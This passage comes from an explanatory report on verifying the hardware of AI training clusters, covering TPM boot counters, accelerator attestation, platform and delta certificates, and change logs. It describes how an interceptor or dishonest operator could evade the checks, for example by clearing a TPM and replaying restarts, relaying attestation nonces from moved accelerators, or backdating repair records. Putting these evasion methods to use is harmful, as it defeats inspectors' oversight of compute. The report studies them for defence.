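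The buyer of a new server can use the reset count much like Micron's counter. The factory takes a signed report before shipping, and the buyer takes another on arrival. The TPM normally adds a secret offset to the counts, different for each signing key, so that outsiders can't use them to track a machine. If the same key signed both reports, the offset cancels when the buyer subtracts one count from the other. The factory's report might show 7,306,112 and the buyer's 7,306,115. The difference should be one, but here it is three, which means there were two unexplained starts.

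The clock gives a rough measure of how long the machine ran, because it counts milliseconds only while it has power. If the clock has advanced by 90 minutes since the factory's final shutdown and the buyer has had the machine on for five, someone probably ran it for about 85 minutes in transit. But the TPM may save the clock to permanent memory only once every 2²² milliseconds, or about 70 minutes, so an interceptor who runs the machine briefly and then cuts the power can leave the saved clock unchanged. The reset count still goes up, and a flag in the next report indicates that the clock may be repeating earlier values.

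The clock is much less useful for measuring how long a node was off. The specification allows it to run up to 15% fast or slow, which is an error of up to 13.5 days over a 90-day audit interval. A two-hour shutdown to swap an accelerator would be too short to distinguish from that error. An administrator can also set the clock forward, and normally does so after startup to make up for the time the machine was off.

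The signatures must stay hard to forge for as long as anyone relies on the reports. Version 185 of the TPM standard adds a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which TPMs can use for attestation keys, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026). Servers with older TPMs may not get it.

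### What clearing the TPM does

An owner can set the reset count back to zero by clearing the TPM, a weakness that Micron's counter is meant to avoid. Clearing wipes the previous owner's data so that the next owner can start afresh, and it also sets the clock and the restart count to zero. *tpm2_readclock(1)*, the tpm2-tools manual page for a program that displays these values, defines the reset count as the number of resets since the last clear.

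An interceptor could clear the TPM to hide two extra starts, but this would also make the previous owner's signing keys unusable. If the factory created such a key before shipping and the buyer insists on a report signed with it, the cleared TPM could not produce one. The buyer would then know that someone had cleared or replaced the TPM, but not what else they had done.

This protection depends on the choice of key. Some keys belong to the TPM's permanent identity rather than to its owner, and the Trusted Computing Group specification allows the TPM to recreate some of them with the same secret value after a clear. Reports signed with these keys also show the true counts, without an offset. In principle, an interceptor could clear the TPM, restart the machine 41 times, set the clock forward to a believable value and send the machine on. At five minutes each, the restarts would take less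 than three and a half hours. The buyer would receive a correctly signed report with the expected count.

The TPM standard offers another kind of counter that is harder to return to an earlier value. If someone deletes one of these counters and creates another with the same name, the new counter starts above every value the old one reached. But software has to send the TPM a command to increase the counter, whereas Micron's circuit reacts to the supply voltage. An interceptor who starts the machine from a different operating system could skip that command.

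When the operator is the suspect, a cleared TPM is hard to interpret because operators may also clear one when they reinstall a server or assign it to a new customer. If an inspector finds that the old key is gone, the operator may offer one of these explanations, and it may be true.

### Intrusion switches and locked first boots

Neither kind of record detects someone opening the machine, but a chassis-intrusion switch, like the one HPE offers, is designed to. The closed lid typically holds down a small switch, and lifting the lid releases it. A battery-powered circuit can store the event until the management controller reads it, so the switch can work while the server has no mains power.

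The entry shows that the lid came off, but not what happened next. A technician who replaces a failed memory module and a thief who takes an accelerator leave the same record. Someone who can reach the switch through a gap may be able to hold it down while lifting the lid, and a switch under the main lid may not cover accelerators on a separate tray. The log can also be trusted only as far as the people who can erase it, who on a training node normally include the operator's own administrators.

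Another approach is to keep the machine from starting until it reaches the right person. *The PIT-Cerberus Framework*, a 2024 conference paper by Podder, Sovereign and colleagues from Colorado State University and the firmware company AMI, describes such a lock. The lock builds on Project Cerberus, an open-source security design for servers that Microsoft began. A separate microcontroller acts as the root of trust and keeps the main firmware from loading.

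Before shipping, the maker stores a registration number in the microcontroller and assigns that number to an authorised user. The microcontroller and the maker's server also agree on a secret key. On delivery, the machine unlocks as follows:

1. The user switches the machine on, logs in to the maker's server from another device and asks to unlock it.
2. The server encrypts the registration number and sends it to the microcontroller, which checks it against the stored one.
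3. The microcontroller creates a one-time password, encrypts it and sends it to the server, which forwards it to the user by secure email or phone.
4. The user enters the encrypted password on the machine. The microcontroller decrypts it, and if it matches the original, the firmware starts to load.

A boot counter reveals an unauthorised start after it happens. PIT-Cerberus is meant to prevent the start, because an attacker needs a running machine to rewrite firmware through software. The machine stays locked if the maker's server is unavailable or the registration number is wrong.

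Podder and colleagues explicitly assume that the microcontroller is tamper-proof and that no one physically tampers with the device, such as by opening it and installing a malicious chip. These assumptions exclude an interceptor who replaces the microcontroller or writes to the firmware chip with a clip-on tool. They suggest packing the machine with tamper-proof seals to protect against such attacks. Excluding physical tampering is a large omission for a design meant for shipping, since the NSA staff in the 2010 newsletter opened the boxes.

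Podder and colleagues also tested the protocol only between two virtual Linux servers, one of which stood in for the microcontroller. The tests showed that the messages worked and that the failures they tried didn't unlock the device, but not that the lock holds on a real server in an attacker's possession. AMI was trying out the framework at the time and planned to use it in production.

### Two alterations compared

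Two cases show how these records differ. In the first, an intruder with a stolen password rewrites the host's main firmware while the node is running. In the second, a technician shuts the node down, replaces accelerator 6 with another of the same model, and restarts the node.

| Record | Firmware rewritten while running | Accelerator swapped while off |
|---|---|---|
| Parts inventory | No change | New serial number, unless the attacker copied the old one |
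| Boot counter | No change until the next start | One more start, like any other |
| Boot measurements | No change until the next start, then a different register 0 | Probably no change |
| Intrusion switch | No change | Lid opening logged, if the switch covers that part |
| PIT-Cerberus lock | Already unlocked | Does not detect the swap |

In the firmware case, a verifier who requests a report after the attack could still receive one with a valid signature, the right nonce and the expected register values. The nonce proves that the signature is fresh, but the measurements were taken when the node last started. If the node started in March and the intruder rewrote its firmware in April, a report signed in May would still describe the March firmware. Restarting the node before requesting the report would expose the change, provided that the code that takes the first measurement is intact.

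The intruder usually needs that restart too, because rewritten main firmware has little effect until the machine loads it. Boot measurements are therefore a good defence against lasting changes to the host's firmware. They offer much less protection against malicious code that exists only in a running machine's memory and disappears at the next start. The management controller is harder to protect this way because it can normally restart while the host keeps running, so altered firmware could take effect there without adding to the TPM's reset count.

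The inventory and the switch are the main ways to detect the swapped accelerator. The boot counter helps only if the shutdown was unexpected. Nodes in a working cluster restart for many ordinary reasons, so one extra start is weak evidence of a swap unless someone independent of the operator knows how many starts to expect.

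## How do accelerators report their own identity and firmware?

A host's inventory is weak evidence about an accelerator because the host mostly records what the accelerator reports about itself. A counterfeit card that reports the genuine card's serial number would match even a signed inventory. Altered firmware can likewise report the version number of the firmware it replaced.

Device attestation closes much of this gap by having the part sign its own report with a secret key. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) describes how to do this for any part of a server. The project is an industry group whose members share data-centre hardware designs, and engineers from IBM, Microsoft, Google, Intel and several other companies contributed to the document.

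### A key from the factory

Each chip receives a random number during manufacture, the unique device secret, which only the chip's key-generating function can read. The chip uses this secret to compute an identity key pair, and the maker signs a certificate for the public key. The chip also creates a separate attestation key pair for signing reports and uses its identity key to sign a certificate for it. A verifier who has only the maker's root public key can check the whole chain:

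- The maker's key signed the certificate for accelerator 6's identity key.
- The identity key signed the certificate for accelerator 6's attestation key.
- The attestation key signed the report.

The Open Compute Project calls the identity key a "trustworthy serial number". Unlike an ordinary serial number, it can't be copied without extracting a private key from the chip.

The design recommends that each chip generate its own secret and identity key. Makers often prefer to generate them outside the chip and inject them, because dedicated equipment is faster and can test the randomness more thoroughly. But then a copy exists outside the chip, at least briefly, and anyone who keeps that copy can impersonate the chip. Makers who follow the design have to report which method they used.

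Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each accelerator at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The post doesn't specify whether the key ever existed outside the chip, which might reasonably concern an inspector from a foreign government.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an architecture from the Trusted Computing Group, mixes a hash of the firmware into the chip's keys. Take a chip with two layers of firmware, *F*₁ and *F*₂, and a unique device secret *U*. In simplified form, the chip computes

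- *s*₁ = *H*(*U* ‖ *H*(*F*₁))
- *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁ ‖ *H*(*F*₂))

The hardware computes *s*₁, blocks all access to *U* until the next reset, and then runs *F*₁. *F*₁ computes *s*₂ and passes it to *F*₂, which derives the attestation key from it.

The formula resembles the one for extending a TPM register, except that the values it produces are secret. If an attacker alters *F*₁, the altered code receives a different *s*₁. The altered code can't compute the original *s*₁ because it can't read *U*, so it can't sign with the genuine firmware's key. A small chip can do all this without a TPM.

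A legitimate firmware update also changes the key, which is a drawback, so the Open Compute design makes the firmware hash optional. Anyone who wants to recognise a chip months later has to know which of its keys stay the same after an update.

### The exchange, step by step

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard for the messages between a device and its verifier. It comes from the DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers. For accelerator 6, an exchange that follows the Open Compute design goes like this:

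1. The verifier and the accelerator agree on a protocol version, a set of features and the cryptographic algorithms to use.
2. The accelerator sends its certificates. The verifier checks each signature up to the maker's root key.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, and the accelerator signs it.
4. The verifier asks for measurements, and the accelerator returns signed hashes of its firmware and security settings.
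5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values.

Step 3 is optional in SPDM, but the Open Compute design requires it. This step detects a counterfeit card that presents a copy of a genuine card's certificates, much as Dell's challenge to the management controller detects a copied inventory certificate.

The design also requires the measurements to include everything that affects the device's security, such as code and configuration, and to leave out data that changes often. A less obvious candidate is the factory serial number that many flash memory chips have. Measuring it would reveal that someone had replaced the chip that stores the firmware.

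On an Nvidia accelerator, the request normally passes through the host. A user's question on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes how the verifying software passes the request to the driver, which then asks a processor inside the accelerator for signed measurements over SPDM. An operator who controls the host can block or delay the report but can't edit it without invalidating the signature. The inspector should therefore count a missing report as a failed check.

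Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a node that runs for three months would produce only one report. The Open Compute design recommends that devices be able to respond to a verifier at any time during normal operation, so that it can keep checking them.

### The maker's reference values

The verifier needs to know what the measurements should be. A reference integrity manifest is a signed file in which the maker lists the expected values for one version of its firmware or driver. Nvidia generates these files when it builds each version. According to its documentation, it stores them outside the customer's systems, where an intruder in those systems can't change them. A wiki page from the IETF, an internet standards body, shows how anyone can list the available manifests with one web request. NSA's *TCG Component RIM* describes a common format that the Trusted Computing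 Group has defined for hardware components such as graphics adapters.

Nvidia's manifests for accelerators cover the firmware, the driver's microcode, fixed hardware settings, and the chip's state after startup and while running. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier reports after comparing them with the accelerator's measurements. The most useful entries for checking a training node are:

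- whether the nonce matches
- whether each certificate is valid, expired or revoked
- whether the measurements match the manifests
- the driver and firmware versions
- whether debugging features are on
- a unique identifier for the accelerator
- optionally, the accelerator's links to switch chips

Nvidia runs a cloud service that makes the comparison and issues a signed result. It also provides software for making the comparison locally. An inspector who uses the local software doesn't have to accept Nvidia's result, but still depends on Nvidia's certificates and manifests. A separate service can verify the host processors, as in a setup Intel documents where its service works alongside Nvidia's.

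A match shows that the accelerator runs a version that Nvidia published. An old version with a known flaw could still match, because the verifier checks each version against the manifest for that version. An inspector would have to set a minimum version and check that the version in the result meets it.

A mismatch doesn't prove tampering either. Nvidia can repair some Hopper accelerators by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the chip's measurements. According to an Nvidia advisory, drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so a repaired accelerator fails attestation. Some Blackwell accelerators can replace a failing memory channel with a spare, as Nvidia's *RAS Repair* explains, so a chip's configuration can change without anyone fitting a new part. This complicates an inspector's job, because an operator can cite a real advisory to explain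 a failed report.

### AMD, Google and Caliptra

Nvidia's public documentation gives an outside verifier most of what it needs, but the position is less clear for the other large makers. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors. Caliptra uses DICE to give the chip an identity and measures the firmware as the chip starts. But AMD and Google's work on Caliptra doesn't prove that a particular AMD accelerator or Google TPU will give an outsider a signed report. To check a report, an inspector would need the maker's root certificate and reference values for every firmware version in use.

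When Google runs its own TPUs, it is both the maker and the operator. An inspector who distrusts the operator then has little reason to trust the maker's certificates, and the whole chain depends on them.

Some proposals give Caliptra a larger role. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design in which a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure would monitor everything entering and leaving an AI chip. The designers recommend building that processor on an open root of trust such as Caliptra, so that outsiders could examine the logic that handles the secret keys. Outsiders would still have to establish that the factory built the chip to that design. The altered doping that Becker and colleagues demonstrated would not appear in any design file.

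### Can confidential computing span several accelerators?

Nvidia developed accelerator attestation for confidential computing, which isolates a program and its data from whoever runs the machine. The program's owner releases secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model, only after the hardware passes attestation. Some descriptions of this technology treat it as limited to one accelerator at a time, which would make it useless for large training runs. That limit was partly real until recently, but it is out of date:

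- On Hopper, the full confidential mode covers one accelerator. A second mode covers eight accelerators and four switch chips and attests both kinds, but leaves the links between accelerators unencrypted, according to Nvidia's announcement of the feature.
- In August 2025, release notes from Nvidia (2025) still listed only single-accelerator support for the Blackwell B200.
- In March 2026, the cloud company Corvex (2026) announced that it was running B200 servers in production with encrypted links between accelerators and attestation of both processors and accelerators.
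- Nvidia now documents support for up to eight accelerators with encrypted links on B200 and B300 servers.
- On Vera Rubin NVL72, a single protected domain covers a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 host processors, according to Nvidia's product page.

In January 2026 VentureBeat called the NVL72 the first rack-scale system with this protection, which implies that AMD and Google had no equivalent at the time. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 Nvidia added a version for dedicated servers without virtual machines and extended support to the earlier Grace Blackwell racks.

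Papers can also mislead readers who assume that one system's limits apply to all hardware. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, list hardware attestation as something their framework will gain from a future Intel feature, but Nvidia accelerators could already sign reports when they wrote the paper.

A training cluster of 100,000 accelerators, at 72 per rack, fills about 1,389 racks, and a verifier has to combine the evidence from all of them. It is also uncertain how much leaving the protection on slows training. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but its published test ran an already trained model on a B300 server, where throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% depending on the load.

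The protection also serves model developers rather than inspectors, by keeping the developers' secrets from cloud providers. An inspector who suspects the developer gains little from that secrecy and mainly needs the signed reports. Those reports may not require the full confidential mode, since Nvidia is also extending attestation to its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool.

### Coverage, part by part

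The following table shows which parts of a node built with recent Nvidia hardware can sign reports. It also covers switch chips, which connect the accelerators to one another and were not in the example node.

| Part | Can it sign a report about itself? | Reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Yes, on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin | Published for firmware and driver |
| Switch chip | Yes, on Hopper's eight-accelerator servers and on the newer NVLink 6 switch | Published for some switch firmware |
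| Network card | Yes, on ConnectX-7, 8 and 9 and BlueField-3 | Published |
| Host processor | Recent AMD and Intel server chips sign measurements of protected virtual machines | Depends on the software installed |
| Management controller | On some servers, including Dell's | Depends on the server maker |
| Memory module | Generally no | None for a signed report |
| Board | No, though a TPM or controller mounted on it may | None for the board itself |
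| Cables | Generally no | None |

The network cards and NVLink 6 switch listed in Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* use SPDM 1.1. The Open Compute design specifies at least version 1.2, so a verifier built strictly to that design might reject them. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists published manifests for the network cards but not for the NVLink 6 switch. Without a manifest, a verifier could confirm that the switch chip is genuine but could not compare its firmware with a reference from Nvidia.

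The management controller is the most troublesome entry. The Open Compute design lets it verify the rest of the server, which suits an operator checking its own machines. But the operator controls it. Lambda, a cloud company, keeps control of the management controller even on servers it rents out with direct hardware access, though it gives the customer access to the TPM. An inspector should therefore send the challenges from a separate machine, which the design also permits.

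Boards and cables have no cryptographic identity to attest. Some cables contain a small memory chip that stores a model and serial number, but anyone who can rewrite the chip can replace these with another cable's.

In the best case, 19 of the example node's 52 parts could produce signed evidence: the eight accelerators, eight network cards, two host processors and management controller. For the other 33, the board and 32 memory modules, the inventory would still rely on unsigned identity data. This coverage is better than it looks from the count, because the 19 include nearly all the parts that run firmware worth attacking.

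### Genuine, approved and unchanged

If the technician replaces accelerator 6 with another genuine X100 that runs current firmware, the new accelerator passes every step of the SPDM exchange, because it has a certificate from the maker and the matching key, and its measurements agree with the manifest. Attestation works correctly in this case but does not detect the swap.

The reason is that people use "attested" for three different statements, and each needs its own evidence:

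| Statement | Evidence | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| This is a genuine chip | Certificates up to the maker's root key, and a signature on a fresh nonce | Pass |
| It runs approved firmware | Signed measurements that match the maker's manifest | Pass |
| It is the same chip in the same node as last month | A saved list of which chip was in which node, and proof of where the chip is now | Fail, if the verifier has the list |

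Nvidia promises evidence that an accelerator is genuine and evidence about its firmware. Showing that it is the same accelerator as at the last audit requires a baseline, which Nvidia's service doesn't supply. The inspector must have recorded an identifier for every accelerator at that audit, along with its node and slot. A hash of the chip's public identity key is a good choice because the chip can prove that it has the matching private key. At 32 bytes for the hash and 8 for the location, the list for 100,000 accelerators takes 4 megabytes.

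The inspector should record the identity key rather than the attestation key. Under DICE, the attestation key may change with the next firmware update, which would make every accelerator in the cluster appear to be new. The Open Compute Project warns that on some devices the identity key also changes if the earliest replaceable firmware does, so the inspector has to check how each accelerator model behaves.

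Nvidia collects the unique identities of accelerators that use its attestation service. In principle, its records could help to show which chips an operator had last month, and the operator couldn't edit them. But Nvidia deletes the identities when it no longer needs them to run and secure the service. The records would also omit any accelerator whose owner never asked for a report.

Proving that the chip is still in the same node is harder than recognising it. A signed report identifies accelerator 6 but not the slot or building it is in. An operator could move the original accelerator to another site, put a different one in slot 6, and forward the inspector's nonce over the network. The original would sign it, and the report would match the saved list. The optional record of links to switch chips could make this swap harder, since the verifier can check whether the accelerators and switch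 chips in a node report being connected to one another. That check would not detect the move if the operator moved the whole connected group.

In a June 2026 conference abstract, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed binding separate components into trusted subsystems, to prevent relayed reports and substituted parts, as one of the problems the industry still has to solve.

A perfect match on both dates wouldn't show that accelerator 6 stayed in its slot between them. The Open Compute design lets a device keep a permanent boot counter and include it in its signed reports. Like Micron's counter, it could reveal that someone had run the accelerator elsewhere. But some devices also restart when they change power state, which, according to the design's text, can make the count an unreliable sign of suspicious activity.

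## How is the record kept valid when a part is legitimately replaced?

A factory inventory describes a machine at one moment, so the inventory is out of date after the first authorised repair. Suppose accelerator 3 in the example node fails and a technician fits a replacement. The replacement's serial number isn't in the maker's signed list, and only the maker can sign a new list, so the next check and every later one will report a mismatch.

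The operator's staff can tolerate one known mismatch. But after a few years of repairs, a node might have six, and anyone trying to decide whether a seventh came from a legitimate replacement would have no signed record to consult.

Dell's signed factory inventory doesn't cover legitimate part replacement. Dell's *Secured Component Verification Reference Guide for Servers* (2020) limits the checking tool to servers that Dell ships directly to the customer, and excludes part replacement and changes by resellers. Dell's May 2023 guide to versions 1.5 to 1.8 of the tool repeats the exclusion. As of May 2026, the PC product didn't support component changes either, and a change to any internal part produced a certificate error, according to Dell's *How to Get Support for Secured Component Verification*. A cloud-based version for PCs is valid for 30 days after delivery or until the hardware or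 BIOS changes, whichever comes first, according to Dell's *How to Use Secured Component Verification (on Cloud)*. Dell evidently sells the product as a check on delivery, not as a record for the machine's working life.

The 2020 guide's list of components that the server tool supports doesn't include accelerators. The tool also didn't support InfiniBand, a type of network that many training clusters use. The repair described below therefore assumes an inventory that covers more than Dell's early one.

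### The platform certificate

A platform certificate is a signed document in which the issuer, usually the machine's maker, asserts that a specific machine contains a unique root of trust, such as a TPM, and a particular set of parts. The Trusted Computing Group published version 2.1 of its standard for these certificates in January 2026.

The main fields go back to version 1.1, the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020):

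| Field | Contents | Required in version 1.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A reference to the certificate for the TPM's permanent key | Yes |
| Platform name | Manufacturer, model and version | Yes |
| Issuer and signature | Who signed the certificate, and the signature over the other fields | Yes |
| Validity period | Start and end dates | Yes |
| Platform serial number | A number that the customer can see on the machine | No |
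| Platform configuration | The list of parts | No |

The holder field binds the certificate to one machine. Each TPM has a permanent key pair, the endorsement key, and the TPM's maker signs a certificate for the public half. To test the binding, a verifier can encrypt a random value that only the TPM with the matching private key can recover. If the TPM returns the right value, the certificate belongs to the machine that contains that TPM.

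The certificate is bound to the TPM, not to the chassis. On servers the TPM is typically an add-on that the buyer has to order, according to NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023). If someone can unplug it and move it to another server, the certificate goes with it. The platform serial number or the list of parts could reveal the move, if the certificate includes them.

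Version 1.1 makes the list of parts optional and classes its contents as "not security related" properties. An issuer who includes the list must give the class, manufacturer and model of each part but may leave out the serial number. Without serial numbers, the certificate would still match after a thief swapped accelerator 6 for another X100. An issuer could realistically omit them, since a sample list for the newer format, in NSA's *Full platform with traits*, identifies a drive by its maker and model alone. An inspector would have to insist on serial numbers, or preferably on a hash of each accelerator's identity key, because the key is harder to copy than a serial number.

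In version 1.1, an entry in the list can give a part a stronger identity by referring to a separate certificate for it. That certificate may refer to others for the part's subcomponents, so a verifier can work down a tree from the node to the accelerator. Version 2.1 also accepts roots of trust other than a TPM, including DICE, which could suit accelerators that already have DICE keys.

Version 2.1 also addresses false alarms. Software can read a network card's details from the card itself or from the table in which the BIOS describes the machine, and the two sources may give different text for the same card. The issuer can now name a registry that identifies how it collected each entry, with separate registries for PCIe devices, storage and the BIOS table. The verifier can then collect the details the same way before comparing them.

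### Recording a change

A delta certificate is a later signed document that records what has changed since an earlier platform certificate. The Trusted Computing Group designed it mainly for resellers and system integrators, companies that add or exchange parts before the machine reaches the customer. Under version 1.1, a delta certificate:

- identifies the certificate that it amends
- repeats the machine's manufacturer, model and version, and any serial number, without alteration
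- lists only the parts and properties that differ, each marked as added, modified or removed
- carries the signature of whoever issued it

A delta certificate can amend the original certificate or an earlier delta, so a machine that several companies have worked on has a chain of deltas. The issuer must check that each delta describes the changes correctly and refers to the right earlier certificate.

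Version 1.1 doesn't allow a delta certificate for a change that replaces the TPM or invalidates the maker's security claims about the startup code. If a node's TPM is soldered to its board, replacing the board also replaces the TPM, so a delta certificate can't link the repaired node to its earlier record. The maker can revoke the old certificate and issue a new one, but the new one is bound to a different TPM. A verifier then needs separate evidence that this is the old node with a new board and not another node.

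Long chains are also awkward, because a verifier needs every link. NSA's *Profile Matrix*, part of the documentation for a certificate tool the agency maintains, lists another type in version 2.1, the "rebase" certificate. The name suggests that it replaces a long chain with a new starting point. If so, whoever signs it becomes responsible for the whole list.

### A repair on the example node

The maker issued a base certificate listing all 52 parts of the node, including accelerator 3, an X100 with serial number 700413. The accelerator fails, and the technician replaces it with an X100 with serial number 701260. Someone with an accepted signing key then issues a delta certificate with two entries, one removing the old accelerator and one adding the new one.

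| Record | Entry for accelerator 3 | Parts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Base certificate | X100, 700413 | 52 |
| Delta certificate | Removed: X100, 700413. Added: X100, 701260 | 2 changes |
| Expected list after the repair | X100, 701260 | 52 |
| New inventory from the node | X100, 701260 | 52 |

Version 1.1 has no field for a part's slot, so the entries identify the accelerator by its serial number. Call the original list *L*₀, the set of removed entries *R*₁ and the set of added entries *A*₁. The expected list is

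*L*₁ = (*L*₀ − *R*₁) ∪ *A*₁

and the verifier checks the repaired node as follows:

1. Check the signature on each certificate, and that the signer of the delta is someone the verifier accepts for this kind of change.
2. Challenge the TPM to confirm that this is the machine in the base certificate.
3. Confirm that the delta refers to that base certificate, and that the part it removes was on the list.
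4. Calculate *L*₁.
5. Collect a new inventory *L*′ from the node, put both lists in the same order and format, and compare *H*(*L*′) with *H*(*L*₁).

The hashes match, so the node passes. If the technician had installed an accelerator other than the one in the delta certificate, the hashes would differ, and comparing the lists would show which entry was wrong.

The check is again as sensitive as it was when the node left the factory. If somebody swaps accelerator 6 a month later, the new inventory differs from *L*₁ in one entry that no certificate covers. The next authorised repair produces a second delta, which amends the first, and the verifier applies the deltas in order.

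A firmware update can go through the same process. The list has an optional field for a part's revision, so an update from revision 4 to revision 5 would appear as a modification. The new value is only a version label, so the verifier still needs signed measurements to confirm which firmware the part runs.

### Who should sign for the repair?

The arithmetic works the same whether a delta certificate is true or false. According to the Trusted Computing Group, any entity can issue a platform certificate, and the verifier's policy determines which issuers to trust. So the record's value after a repair depends on what the signer could have known and whether it has a reason to lie.

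| Signer | What the signer can know | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | That it made the new accelerator, and where it shipped it | Whether anyone fitted it in this node |
| Integrator or reseller | What its own staff changed, usually before delivery | Everything that happened afterwards |
| Operator | What its own technicians did | Whether the operator is telling the truth |
| Independent witness | What the witness saw and tested during the repair | Whatever the witness could not see or test |

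For an operator worried about intruders, its own signature on the updated record is enough. Diamond and colleagues expected that even IT departments might create verifiable descriptions of machines. The operator should keep the signing key from repair technicians, because a dishonest one could steal an accelerator and sign for its replacement.

That signature is less useful to an outside inspector. It prevents the operator from later denying that it made the statement, which has some value if the statement turns out to be false, but it doesn't make the statement true.

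The maker's signature is harder for the operator to obtain dishonestly, but most makers don't watch repairs in their customers' buildings. A maker might instead confirm from its shipping and returns records that it sent accelerator 701260 to this operator on 2 March and received number 700413 back, faulty, on 20 March. Combined with the operator's signed account of the repair, this is fairly strong evidence, since a false account would have to agree with records that the operator doesn't keep. This works only for parts that are returned to the maker. Operators may prefer to destroy a part that could hold confidential data, and then the maker can vouch for the new accelerator but not for what happened to the old one.

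A witness who stands next to the technician gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive option. The witness could do part of the job remotely by sending a challenge to accelerator 3 before the repair and another to its replacement afterwards, then signing the results. But an accelerator that has failed may be unable to answer, and a missing final report is equally consistent with a real failure and with an operator unplugging a working accelerator and taking it away.

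### An append-only log of changes

Signatures alone don't stop an operator from backdating a record. The issuer chooses the start date on a certificate. Version 1.1 recommends using the time of issue, but the signature doesn't show whether the issuer did. An operator that signs its own delta certificates could swap accelerator 6 in June, then sign a delta dated March when an inspector announces a visit.

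An append-only log prevents this by adding each change in the cluster to a running hash, the way a TPM extends a register. The latest value, called the head, depends on every entry and their order.

The operator can quickly recompute the whole chain, so the log offers no protection while only the operator has a copy of the head. The inspector needs to receive heads as the log grows. Daily heads take up less than 12 kilobytes a year. The operator then can't pass off an entry added in June as a March entry, because none of the heads from March to May cover it.

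To check the log, the inspector recomputes the heads from the entries and compares them with the saved ones. With a tree of hashes, this check takes less work and reveals less. For a log of a million entries, the operator can supply about 20 hashes to show that the new log contains the old one unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a public system for recording website certificates, uses the same technique.

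An operator might also keep two logs and show a different one to each inspector. Inspectors can catch this by comparing the log heads they received, without revealing anything about the entries.

The log preserves entries whether or not they are true. For example, the operator could remove accelerator 3 on 4 March while it still works, send it to an undeclared site, fit a replacement and record the same day that the old one failed. The operator could also swap a part without recording it, but the node's inventory would then not match the expected list.

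The log still helps against false entries, because it makes the operator commit to an account before knowing what other evidence will turn up. The maker's returns records may show that number 700413 never came back, or the accelerator may reappear in another machine. A signed report from an hour before the supposed failure may also show the accelerator working normally, although many parts work normally until they fail.

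### Dell's filings on replaceable and wandering parts

Dell has filed patent applications on both halves of this problem, updating the list and finding parts that have moved, but the applications aren't evidence that Dell has built either.

*Systems and Methods for Authenticating Hardware of an Information Handling System* (2023) describes a machine that updates its own record. The factory stores a signed certificate listing the replaceable hardware. When the machine changes hands, a security processor on its board compares the list with the hardware it detects. If the hardware changes later, the security processor starts a routine that generates a new certificate, and a small certificate authority inside the processor signs it. The machine uses the new certificate the next time it powers on.

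The design is partly for rented machines. A renter can load their own keys into the server's security processor, and the instructions for generating a new certificate can depend on their credentials. An owner can also store a new certificate during what the application calls "trusted administration".

In the example, a certificate signed by the node would show that the security processor detected accelerator 701260. This is better evidence than an entry typed by the operator, because the processor starts from code that nobody can rewrite and keeps the signing key inside it. But the processor can't distinguish a repair from a theft, so a person still has to approve each change. If the processor signed for every change automatically, a thief's replacement would also get a valid certificate.

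One version in the application identifies parts by part number or model number. This would make repairs convenient, since one X100 could replace another without a new certificate, but it would also miss a swap between two accelerators of the same model.

*Component Tracking for Information Handling Systems* (2023) deals with where parts go. At the factory, Dell would store a signed inventory certificate on each machine and put a copy of the details in a central database. When a machine starts, a program that runs before the operating system compares the detected parts with the certificate and reports the result to the database. The database then responds to three kinds of result:

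- If the parts match, it records that they are still in place.
- If a part is missing, it can search for reports of that part in other machines.
- If a machine reports a part that isn't on its certificate, it can check whether the part came from another machine and notify that machine. The machine that found the part can also stop starting up.

The application connects this with warranties and technical support, whose terms may forbid customers from moving parts between machines. An inspector could also use these records. If the operator's log lists accelerator 700413 as failed in March and a node in another building reports it in May, the log entry is probably false, or at least needs an explanation.

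Unlike a maintenance log, a database kept by the maker would also be outside the operator's control. But it would show a diverted accelerator in its new machine only if that machine ran the program and reported its parts accurately, and a machine at an undeclared site would presumably do neither. The application describes tracking parts by codes stored in their memory, so a part with a rewritten code could also escape notice. The database would therefore be better at finding careless or unauthorised reuse within a fleet than at finding a deliberately hidden accelerator.

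### From delivery to daily use

A chain of certificates needs a trustworthy first link, which the buyer can establish on delivery. NSA's 2023 guide describes how to do this for servers and PCs, beginning with the purchase contract. The buyer should require the maker to supply a TPM and a platform certificate, and require each reseller to issue a delta certificate for any hardware it changes. The contract should also let the buyer return a machine that fails the acceptance test.

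When the machine arrives, the buyer's receiving department runs an automated test, preferably on an isolated network in case the machine is compromised. The test checks three things:

- Secure Boot, which lets only approved software start, is on.
- The TPM is enabled and activated.
- The platform certificate has a valid signature, and its list matches the parts in the machine.

NSA advises starting with a pilot programme. A buyer who can't yet automate the test may have to check a random sample, but the aim is to test every machine. After acceptance, the buyer sets firmware passwords and restricts which devices the machine can boot from. The guide also recommends preferring parts that support SPDM, so that buyers can eventually verify drives, memory and network cards directly.

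A buyer can return a machine that fails a check without working out why it failed. That isn't an option for a node that has been training a model for eight months, so its operator has to investigate the mismatch and either record a legitimate change or treat the node as compromised.

Diamond and colleagues, whose demonstration the NSA guide cites, took the checks further into the machine's life. Their equipment included servers from Dell, HPE and Intel, laptops from Dell, HP and Lenovo, and an enclosure with three Seagate drives. Each maker's machines needed somewhat different software:

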